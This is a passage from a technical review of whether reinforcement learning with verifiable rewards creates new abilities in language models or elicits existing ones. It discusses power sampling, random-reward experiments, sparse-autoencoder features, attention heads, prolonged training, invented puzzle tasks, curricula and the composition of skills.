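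Calculating the rescaled probabilities directly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) that needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The program generates a passage, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then decides at random whether to keep the rewrite, with odds that favor the version more probable under the base model. If the rewrites were ordinary samples at temperature 1, then at α = 4 the program would always accept a more probable version and would accept a version half as probable one time in eight. With enough repetitions, the passages follow the sharpened distribution. In the experiments, the program extended each response in blocks of 192 tokens and attempted 10 rewrites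 after each block, without using a checker or a known answer.

The comparison was with GRPO training on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. These are scores on a single final response:

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
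| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 87% of GRPO's gain in mathematics and beat GRPO in programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. Low temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's mathematics gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Phi results are less useful because GRPO barely improved that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming, so power sampling's 60-point lead in programming mostly reflects a bad training run.

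Power sampling also avoided the loss of coverage that often follows RLVR. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for MATH-500 responses, which averaged 679 tokens. GRPO also takes a lot of computation, but a developer trains the model only once, whereas power sampling requires extra computation for every answer. The multiplier also grows with response length. At the same settings, a 10,000-token response would require generating about 130 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so the method as it stands is impractical for the long reasoning of models like R1.

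These results are strong evidence that GRPO mostly elicited existing ability in the two Qwen runs, because the base model produced comparable results within a modest budget and without information about correctness. They don't extend to every run, because power sampling favors probable responses whether or not they are right. If a model gives a correct solution 10% of the time and one particular wrong solution 30% of the time, α = 4 changes the ratio between them from 1:3 to 1:81. Reinforcement learning with a checker would move the ratio the other way. Power sampling therefore works only where the model's more probable solutions tend to be correct, as they evidently do for these models on these benchmarks. It can't explain gains on problems where the model gives a particular wrong solution more often than a correct one.

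### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with the useful information removed from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several reward rules and measured the change in its MATH-500 score.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
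| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever the model gained from them must have come from the model itself. But the same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards, which push every token up as often as down, to GRPO's clipping rule. With typical settings, once a token's probability has risen by 20% within a round of updates, positive advantages stop raising it further, but negative ones can still lower it. A token that starts at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens but not common ones, and over many updates the model's common behaviors become more common.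 When the researchers removed the clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

Whether this helps depends on the habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing Python code and predicting the output without running it. It did this in about 65% of its responses before training and over 90% afterward, even with uninformative rewards, and the method was fairly accurate for that model. A model family without such a useful habit has less to gain. Researchers can test this explanation by controlling the pretraining data. Training doesn't always increase code use, though. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on negative interference, Qwen2.5-Math models used code less as training with correct rewards went on.

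Memorization may also be part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for fewer than one in twenty. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen in pretraining, only correct rewards consistently improved the Qwen model. If random rewards helped it recall MATH-500 answers, that would still be elicitation, but of memorized answers rather than reasoning.

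The size of such gains also depends on how researchers measure the untrained model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH-500 in Karan and Du's evaluation and 68.8% in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Training it with GRPO on MATH problems then added 28.9 points in the first study and 6.0 in the second. Lowering the temperature alone raised the untrained model's score to 69.0%, so a gain of 20 or 30 points may come largely from making the model's output less random.

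The sample-difficulty study is another test, with a reward that is correct but contains very little information. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in separate runs, each on a single problem. The untrained model scored 64.0% on MATH-500. Training on one problem of medium difficulty (one the model solved in some but not all of 8 attempts) raised the score to between 64.6% and 72.0%, with an average of 67.3% across ten such problems. Training on the full set of MATH problems raised it to 70.0%. One problem can't teach a model competition mathematics, so a general improvement from it is good evidence of elicitation. Three runs on problems the model never solved earned no reward, and their scores stayed within about a point of the untrained model's.

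Training on a single hard problem had much less predictable effects. When the model did begin to earn rewards, its final MATH-500 score ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%. On one geometry problem, a rewarded response gave only the answer, 40, with no reasoning. During training on that problem, the model learned to skip the reasoning, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A reward with little information can therefore amplify a harmful habit as easily as a useful one, and it is partly luck that the habits of Qwen models suit mathematics benchmarks.

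These experiments support elicitation only when a model improves with uninformative rewards. If it improves with correct rewards but not with random ones, training may have created an ability, or training may have needed correct rewards to pick out rare successes that the model could already produce.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Reflection is another behavior that people first credited to reinforcement learning and then found in base models. Liu et al. and Kou et al. found that some base models already write "wait", but a model can write "wait" without correcting anything.

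*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah et al., 2025) tested whether pretrained models could reach the right answer after errors were inserted into their chains of reasoning. This ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily as pretraining continued. OLMo-2-7B showed it on all six tasks after 4 trillion tokens. Because the test supplies the flawed reasoning, it shows that base models can recover from an error but doesn't measure how often they would stop to look for one. Reinforcement learning could still greatly change that propensity.

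### Tracking features with a sparse autoencoder

All the evidence so far comes from models' outputs. A different approach is to look for new components inside the trained model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the list has 1,536 numbers, and a single one of them rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that describes the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

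activations ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient z measures how active the feature is. Training optimizes the SAE to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the coefficients at zero. Researchers then name a feature after the text on which it is most active, such as line breaks or plus signs.

Separately trained SAEs number their features differently, which makes it hard to compare a model before and after training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved this by training one SAE on activations from the starting model and 12 later checkpoints of the same GRPO run, so they could follow each feature through training. The SAE had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

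Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were near the model's output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the beginnings of new steps, and the markers around mathematical notation. Features for the things and units mentioned in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

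To test whether these features caused the improvement, Du and colleagues steered the starting model by adding the strengthened directions to its activations. They graded the responses both strictly, requiring the answer in the right tags or box as the training reward did, and leniently, ignoring the format.

| | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading | Used the required format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
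| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy. But the lenient scores show that most of that gain was formatting, and the differences in lenient accuracy are too small to establish with this sample. In one example, the starting model correctly worked out the answer, 7, but lost the point for leaving out the tags. The run therefore offers little evidence about mathematical ability either way. With 2,000 more training steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format.

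Du and colleagues also ran a sampling test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 29 GSM8K word problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, which is elicitation by any reasonable sampling budget. But the problems were never far beyond the model's ability, since they were selected based on a single failed attempt in which it always chose the most probable next token. With ordinary sampling, it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, and its pass@8 was 78%, so a GRPO group of 8 would usually have contained a success to reinforce.

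On GSM8K, giving the base model a few worked examples in its prompt raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the 76.0% reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. A short prompt can't account for the remaining 16 points, though drawing many samples from the base model might.

### Features that matter but can't be injected

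A second set of features seemed to take part in the arithmetic itself. Du and colleagues selected them partly because they were active in the starting model's rare correct responses. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. The trained model therefore relied on the arithmetic features, but forcing them to be active in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained through reinforcement learning.

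The starting model already used these features when it happened to succeed, so the result doesn't show that training created the other 28 points' worth of ability. The difference was that the features faded as the starting model wrote its response but stayed active in the trained model. Holding a feature at a fixed strength also only crudely imitates a calculation that changes from token to token, so a failed injection may only mean that the researchers injected the feature badly. A successful injection still shows that the starting model could already use the feature.

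The SAE could also have missed a new feature. It left 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations unexplained and 54% in the final model's, and a new feature could be in that remainder. The main measurements of change also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution. Different kinds of sparse SAE, trained on the same activations, found only modestly similar features, with an average similarity of about 0.30 on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones scored about 0.05. A feature missing from one SAE may therefore be present in another. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task with features known in advance to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it.

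### Thirteen emerging features

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* claims the opposite. The researchers used a temporal SAE, which encourages some features to stay stable across neighboring tokens, on the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They scored each feature by how much more strongly it activated on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Thirteen features scored near zero in the first few checkpoints of a GRPO run and clearly above zero by the end. The researchers describe these features as reasoning behaviors that training constructed from scratch.

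The four features they describe in detail make this hard to accept. One is active on "The final answer is" followed by a box, another on the openings of solution steps, such as "Determine the angles", a third on "we can write", and the fourth on words such as "test" and "using". Base models write all of these. If training makes a phrase more common or moves it to a more regular place in the solution, the corresponding feature can score higher even if the model can't do anything new.

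The method is also biased toward finding features that emerge during training. The researchers trained the SAE on the last checkpoint, so its dictionary contains the features that were prominent at the end and may describe earlier checkpoints less well. The score subtracts a feature's activity on other words from its activity on reasoning words, so a feature that is equally active on both will score about zero, just as an inactive one would. If that feature then becomes more selective for reasoning words, its score will rise even though it was already active.

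The study's own training runs provide a better test. The researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems and counted the features that emerged in only one of the three.

| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | – | 30.9% |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

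The model trained on hard problems had at least seven times as many emerging features as either of the other models, but it hardly improved. If emerging features were new abilities, it should have improved the most. Many of the features that hard problems strengthened were active on superficial things like the letters that label points in a diagram.

The case for a new ability would be stronger if the feature were absent from the starting model even in its rare successes. Removing the feature from the trained model would also have to make particular problems unsolvable, and the starting model would have to have failed those problems in a very large number of attempts. The evidence for the 13 features is when they appeared and which words activate them. The researchers also trained a model with a method that partly rewarded the activity of reasoning features in general. Its average accuracy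 was 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. This suggests that such features are useful training signals, but it doesn't show that any of them were new.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) estimated which heads contribute to a model's reasoning before and after training, and called a head emergent if it contributed only afterward. The architecture fixes the number of heads, so an emergent head is an existing one that has taken on a larger role.

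Emergent attention heads accumulated during supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and most of them remained. GRPO produced far fewer in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. GRPO involved many more heads in a small Llama model that started out weaker at mathematics.

The causal tests are more relevant to whether RL creates behavior. Park and colleagues changed the strength of heads in the untrained model that had emerged as important after 100 steps of GRPO. Halving their strength cut the untrained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one. If that drop is real, the heads were already doing something useful before training. But the effects are hard to interpret, because accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 56% to 60% when the researchers strengthened the heads by 30%, and to 63% when they halved their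 strength. If the heads simply contained a mathematical skill, strengthening and weakening them should not both raise accuracy.

Removing emergent heads from distilled models gave equally mixed results. A 1.5B model dropped from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025, while a 7B model improved from 40.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways, and connect this to earlier findings that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a model's weights. But a small change to existing parts can be enough to make a model solve problems it practically never solved before, so neither observation settles how the model's behavior changed.

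## Problems the starting model never solved

The most direct way to test whether reinforcement learning creates behavior is to find problems that a model fails in every attempt, train it, and see whether it can then solve them. Several research groups have done this, and a few trained models went from no successes to nearly perfect scores. How much this proves depends on why the starting model failed. It may have been practically unable to find the solutions, or it may have needed more attempts. It may also have been close to a solution but failed because, for example, it didn't know the answer format or had too few chances to use a tool.

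### Prolonged training

ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested whether a much longer run than usual would add new abilities. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty comes to outweigh the reward. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically updates the reference copy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and clears the optimizer's memory of earlier updates each time.

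*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from NVIDIA, describes a run of this kind. The run started from the same distilled 1.5B Qwen model as ProRL and used about 136,000 training tasks, including 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems and 37,000 logic puzzles. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, and the model sampled at a temperature of 1.2 because 0.6 had made early training unstable. The run had eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU hours. The researchers reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and one reset reversed a sharp drop in programming scores. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, and some came with new data or settings, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

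Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. But an unknown part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, because the starting model had put its answers in a box instead of the required tags and so did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles. On harder puzzle types, including games, the model often made no meaningful progress despite the long training. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the model lacked the necessary skills or background knowledge and might need fine-tuning on examples first.

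The claim that ProRL created new abilities depends largely on puzzles like these. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) singles out two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the starting model had performed poorly. But when Wu and colleagues recounted with far more attempts per problem, ProRL lost more problems than it gained, and the starting model solved some of the puzzles that had looked entirely new. Most of ProRL's improvement therefore seems to have come from solutions that the starting model could already produce, though rarely.

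### A puzzle language the model had never seen

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a set of programming tasks, to test for creation under tighter control. One part comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of colored squares. A "puller" removes the color at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different place depending on that color, and a "painter" adds a color to the end. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects all others, including any that go in circles forever.

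The researchers invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the model's pretraining data. The prompt explains the notation and gives one simple example. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a certain run of colors, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject all others.

Sun and colleagues used 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Pooled, those failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%, and pooling is more reasonable here than usual because the puzzles all call for the same method. The researchers then tried three ways of training the model:

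| Reward during GRPO training | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Only for passing every test | Training stalled |
| For the share of tests passed | The partial score leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| First for the share of tests passed, then only for passing every test | Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps, then nearly all were |

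After the third kind of training, the model solved the whole test set. This is probably the cleanest demonstration that reinforcement learning can bring behavior into a model's accessible support. Nobody showed the model a correct factory for these puzzles, and it had no search procedure or tools.

However, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, like ProRL's starting model, was not a base model. It had already been instruction-tuned, and it may have learned its way of planning a program then.

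### What partial credit supplied

With a pass-or-fail reward, a group of 16 failures produces no update, however close some of them came. Partial credit separates the failures. Suppose a puzzle has ten tests, five with tapes the factory should accept and five with tapes it should reject. Of 16 programs, eight don't run at all, six reject every tape, and two accept only tapes that begin with the right colors:

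| Program | Tests passed | Advantage with pass-or-fail reward | Advantage with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't run (8 programs) | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Rejects everything (6 programs) | 5 of 10 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Accepts tapes that begin with the pattern (2 programs) | 6 of 10 | 0 | +1.28 |

Partial credit shows the model which failures are closer to a solution. This information comes from the tests, which specify what a correct factory does to each tape. In Li and Liu's terms, this is crossing a barrier, because the checker can detect partial progress and training can preserve it.

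The example also suggests why partial credit wasn't enough by itself. A factory that rejects everything gets half credit, and many attempts to improve it would get less. Training can also stall on programs that pass most of the tests, because a program that passes nine out of ten gets nearly as much reward as a correct one. Switching to the pass-or-fail reward means that these partly correct programs no longer get any reward.

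Steadily reinforcing a rare success should also produce a sudden jump in score, like the one that Sun and colleagues say marks the moment the model discovered the key strategy. When successes are so rare that a group almost never contains more than one, the number of successes available to reinforce is proportional to the success rate p. In a simple model of the process, p then grows at a rate proportional to p², so 1/p falls at a constant rate. As p rises from 0.1% to 1%, 1/p falls from 1,000 to 100, and as p rises from 1% to 10%, 1/p falls from 100 to 10. If the first stage lasted 450 steps, the second would last about 45.

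The flat stretch also contained more successes than it might seem. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 responses each, so 450 steps produced 345,600 responses. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, about 35 would have been correct. So partial credit seems to have enabled the model to find solutions occasionally, and the pass-or-fail stage then made them common. The researchers call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to generalize. The resemblance is loose, because the model had been failing on its training puzzles too.

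### How new the method was

Sun and colleagues published two responses to the blue-red-red-red puzzle, one from before training and one from after. The untrained model had the right general idea of using a finite-state machine to track how much of the pattern had appeared so far. But its program left out the keywords that declare each node's type. It also rejected the tape at the first wrong color, so even with the keywords added it would have accepted only tapes that begin with the pattern.

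The trained model used the same kind of machine and got the details right. It declared every node, handled all four colors, and returned to an earlier state after a mismatch instead of giving up. If this pair is typical, training mostly taught the model to carry out a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar notation, rather than a new algorithm. Judged by its outcome, that still counts as creation, since the model could not practically produce a working factory before. A useful test would be to give the untrained model several solved puzzles from other families in its prompt. If it then produced correct factories, the notation would have been the main obstacle.

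### Where the recipe failed

Partial credit did not help with every family of puzzles. In PREPEND, the factory has to put certain colors at the front of the tape, but painters can only add colors to the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker and then the new colors, move each original color from the front to the back, and remove the marker when it reaches the front. With partial credit, the model's score rose a little and leveled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program, probably because nearly correct factories for this task still leave the wrong colors on the tape and so pass few tests.

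Practice on easier puzzles worked only if they resembled the target puzzles. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model learned HAS almost perfectly when the intermediate puzzles involved matching repeated patterns, but its success rate remained low when they involved reading colors as binary digits and comparing numbers.

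A experiment on transfer used a different task, writing a program that predicts where objects will be after bouncing around inside a polygon. The model could solve some of the basic problems before training, so its success rate did not start at zero. After 300 steps of pass-or-fail training on six kinds of basic problem, it solved 70–85% of new basic problems and 50–75% of slightly harder ones. It solved less than 10% of the hard ones, which had faster objects and smaller containers. It did well on problems that combined two features it had practiced separately.

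The model scored near zero on scenes arranged so that the motion repeats perfectly. A correct general simulator would handle repeating motion like any other, so the model had probably learned programs that work only for typical scenes. These test problems also used a different prompt format, which may have contributed to the low scores.

### Dense rewards that contain nothing

Partial credit works only if some failed attempts earn more than others. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several methods that seem to offer a richer reward but calculate it from final successes. The task was to find a path from the center of a star-shaped network to the tip of one of its ten branches, with ten nodes on each path. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never earned a reward. A model that followed a random branch without mistakes would have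 been right a tenth of the time, so the starting model evidently couldn't do even that.

One of the methods, VinePPO, scores each step of a solution by its effect on the chance of success. It has the model complete the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and rewards the step if the success rate goes up. When every completion fails, both rates are zero, so every step scores zero. A second method uses another model, called a prover, to write the completions. With provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the problems, about half or more of the steps received a nonzero score, but the model still learned nothing and often ended up repeating words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model they were supposed to guide. A third method, which rewards the model for at least one success in several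 attempts, had no successes to reward.

The model did learn the harder task from ordinary pass-or-fail rewards when half the training problems were easier ones, with five branches and five-node paths. One of the provers was trained only on the five-branch problems, yet it solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones. Practice on problems a model can sometimes solve can therefore lead it to frequently solve harder ones on which it had no observed successes, even without any reward on those harder problems.

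As with DELTA, only some easier problems helped. When the training data included two-branch networks, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When it included two-node paths, the model learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search. In both cases it failed the ten-branch problems. Training succeeded when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the difficulties, so a developer may not need to know in advance which problems will help.

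### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues applied a curriculum to competition mathematics but added help from a stronger "teacher" model. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to measure how many attempts the model needed. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near or beyond its limit, ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the procedure twice. Over the three rounds, each of the five models learned from 60 to 103 teacher solutions.

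Average coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues also counted the problems each model never solved on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The five starting models had 538 such failures, counting a problem once for each model that never solved it. Training turned 226 of these into successes. The trained models had 350 failures in total, which implies 38 new failures on problems the same models had solved before training.

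Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the same paper reports a count of 86. Excluding that model, 173 of the 452 initially unsolved problems (38%) were solved after training, which is still far too many to attribute to chance.

Some of the starting models also did suspiciously badly. On single attempts at MATH-500, a Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 scored 15.2%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. Distilled models write very long responses, so a tight length limit could explain this, but Cai and colleagues don't report the limit they used. If many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer, training may have raised coverage by teaching the model to finish. Ordinary RLVR, without any teacher, raised the plain Qwen3-8B model's coverage on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.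 RLVR usually lowers coverage, so a gain that large also suggests that something other than mathematical ability limited the starting model's score.

For the remaining problems, success may have been rare rather than impossible, since a model that succeeds about 1% of the time can still fail 256 times in a row. The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

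### Agents with a search tool

An agent is a model that acts in several rounds, using tools and reading the results before it continues. Zhai and colleagues measured what they call PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of tool use per attempt. Varying T lets researchers check whether an agent fails because it needs more rounds.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions with a search tool that returns one of ten paragraphs. Half of the 200 training questions were comparisons, where the agent can look up two things independently. The other half were bridge questions, where it needs the result of the first search to know what to search for next. One copy of the model learned by GRPO with a reward for the right answer, and another by imitating one worked example for each of the same questions. The test set had 100 questions of each type, plus 100 mathematics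 problems without the tool. With 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt, the models solved:

| | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the starting model lacked at any sampling budget. On bridge questions, the trained agent gained five and lost one relative to the starting model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Comparison questions had the same split, and a combined split at least as uneven as ten gains to two losses would happen about 4% of the time. But 150 training steps earlier, the agent had been only one question ahead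 of the starting model in each category.

A lack of searches also can't explain why the starting model never solved the five bridge questions. It solved 67 bridge questions with one search, 76 with two, and 77 with five, so searches beyond the second barely helped. The trained agent also leveled off at about two searches. In all five cases, the starting model found the paragraph with the information it needed for its second search, but then rephrased the first question, made the second query too specific, or picked out the wrong name.

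The starting model could probably solve these questions, but only rarely. After 64 failures, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, and at that rate a group of 8 rollouts contains a success nearly a third of the time. Zhai and colleagues think training reweighted strategies the starting model already had. On single attempts at bridge questions, the trained agent was slightly less accurate than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%), but it overtook the starting model at around four attempts. Its searches were also more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. More varied attempts can raise coverage without any new ability, and a higher temperature might have done the same for the starting model. The researchers ran every test at a temperature of 0.7 and list other temperatures among the most important things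 to try next.

The comparison with imitation is statistically stronger, since the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the imitator didn't and failed only one that the imitator solved. But the worked examples came from a fixed template, and the imitator's searches became very repetitive, with only 14.7 different sequences on average, so better examples might have closed the gap.

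### The conditions for success

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Experiment | Task | Reward | Outside help or easier problems | Length of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions | Pass-or-fail or partial, depending on the task | None beyond the mixture of tasks | About 16,000 GPU hours |
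| Sun and colleagues (HAS) | Puzzles in an invented notation | Partial, then pass-or-fail | None | About 450 steps between the switch to pass-or-fail and the jump |
| Prakash and Buvanesh | Paths in artificial networks | Pass-or-fail | Easier networks | Up to 1,000 steps |
| Cai and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Pass-or-fail | 60–103 teacher solutions per model | Three rounds |
| Zhai and colleagues | Factual questions with search | Pass-or-fail | None | 1,000 steps |

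The clearest cases of creation involve artificial tasks with rules simple enough for a small model to learn completely. Pretraining has done little to prepare the model for these tasks, so reinforcement learning has a lot of room to help. In competition mathematics, a model has already seen most of the standard methods, and the problems it still fails may need knowledge that no reward can supply. Success on HAS therefore may not carry over to mathematics, and Prakash and Buvanesh give the same caution about their own results.

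A more detailed reward helps only when the differences between failed attempts point toward a solution, as they did for HAS but apparently not for PREPEND. Easier problems help when they require the same procedure as the hard ones. In both experiments that varied the easier problems, some of those problems taught the model a shortcut or an unrelated skill.

The length of training and how often the model returns to the same kind of problem both matter. The successful HAS run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped after 400 steps. During the 450 flat steps, the model saw each of the 742 training puzzles about 29 times. In *Scaling Up RL*, with batches of 256 and 136,000 tasks, one pass through the data would take more than 500 steps. Sun and colleagues argue that large mixed training sets can hide the creation of new behavior, because the model seldom revisits any one hard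 problem and easier problems dominate the average score. However, Chen and colleagues' study of overtraining found that training longer on a fixed set can also do harm.

### New mathematics from commercial models

When a company's most advanced model proves a theorem that no mathematician had proved, the proof alone doesn't show which stage of training made it possible, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning created the ability. The proof is good evidence that the model didn't copy the answer from its pretraining data. If a proof-checking program accepts the proof, it also can't be a lucky guess at a final number.

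A new commercial model usually differs from the previous one in many ways, including its size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, amount of reinforcement learning, and the tools and computing time available when it answers. Any of these differences could cause an improvement. A base model can also produce text that nobody has written before, so the novelty of a proof doesn't show whether reinforcement learning elicited or created the ability to write it.

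A published proof could come from either elicitation or creation, depending on how often the starting model would have found it. If the rate was once in 100,000 attempts, a company with enough computing power could have obtained the proof without the training. If it was once in 10¹⁵, training created the ability for all practical purposes.

To tell the two apart, the company would have to run the starting model on the same problems, using prompts suited to that model and the same tools, proof checker and number of attempts, and publish both the failures and the successes. Scores from several checkpoints during the reinforcement learning run would also help, because they could show whether the model began to solve a problem after practice on easier ones. Without such a comparison, a new proof is evidence of what the finished system can do but gives very little evidence of what reinforcement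 learning added.

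## Learning to combine skills the model already has

A model can sometimes do every step of a problem and still fail because it can't combine the steps. If reinforcement learning then teaches it to combine them, the model gains a new ability built from skills it already had. To be sure which skills a model has, several research groups have first taught it those skills, mostly in artificial tasks, and then tested whether reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them.

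An atomic skill is one that an experiment treats as a single step. A composition feeds the result of one step into the next, and its depth is the number of steps. Suppose func_16 deletes a letter that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts brackets around every character. A model with both atomic skills can compute that func_16(aab) is ab and that func_15(ab) is «a»«b». The composition func_15(func_16(aab)) has depth 2 and evaluates to «a»«b». Reversing the order gives func_16(func_15(aab)), which is «a»«a»«b» because the brackets separate the two a's before func_16 can delete one. To solve such problems, a model must be able to compute each function, apply the functions in the right order, and pass on the intermediate result.

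### The arithmetic of depth

If a model gets each step right with probability s, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it solves a problem of depth d with probability s^d.

| Accuracy per step | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

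A model that could already combine steps can therefore seem to have learned to do so when it has only become more accurate at each step. Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 90% less than doubles the score on single steps, but it multiplies the score at depth 5 by about 19. At depth 10, with 16 samples per problem, the model would solve almost no problems before the improvement and nearly every problem at least once afterward.

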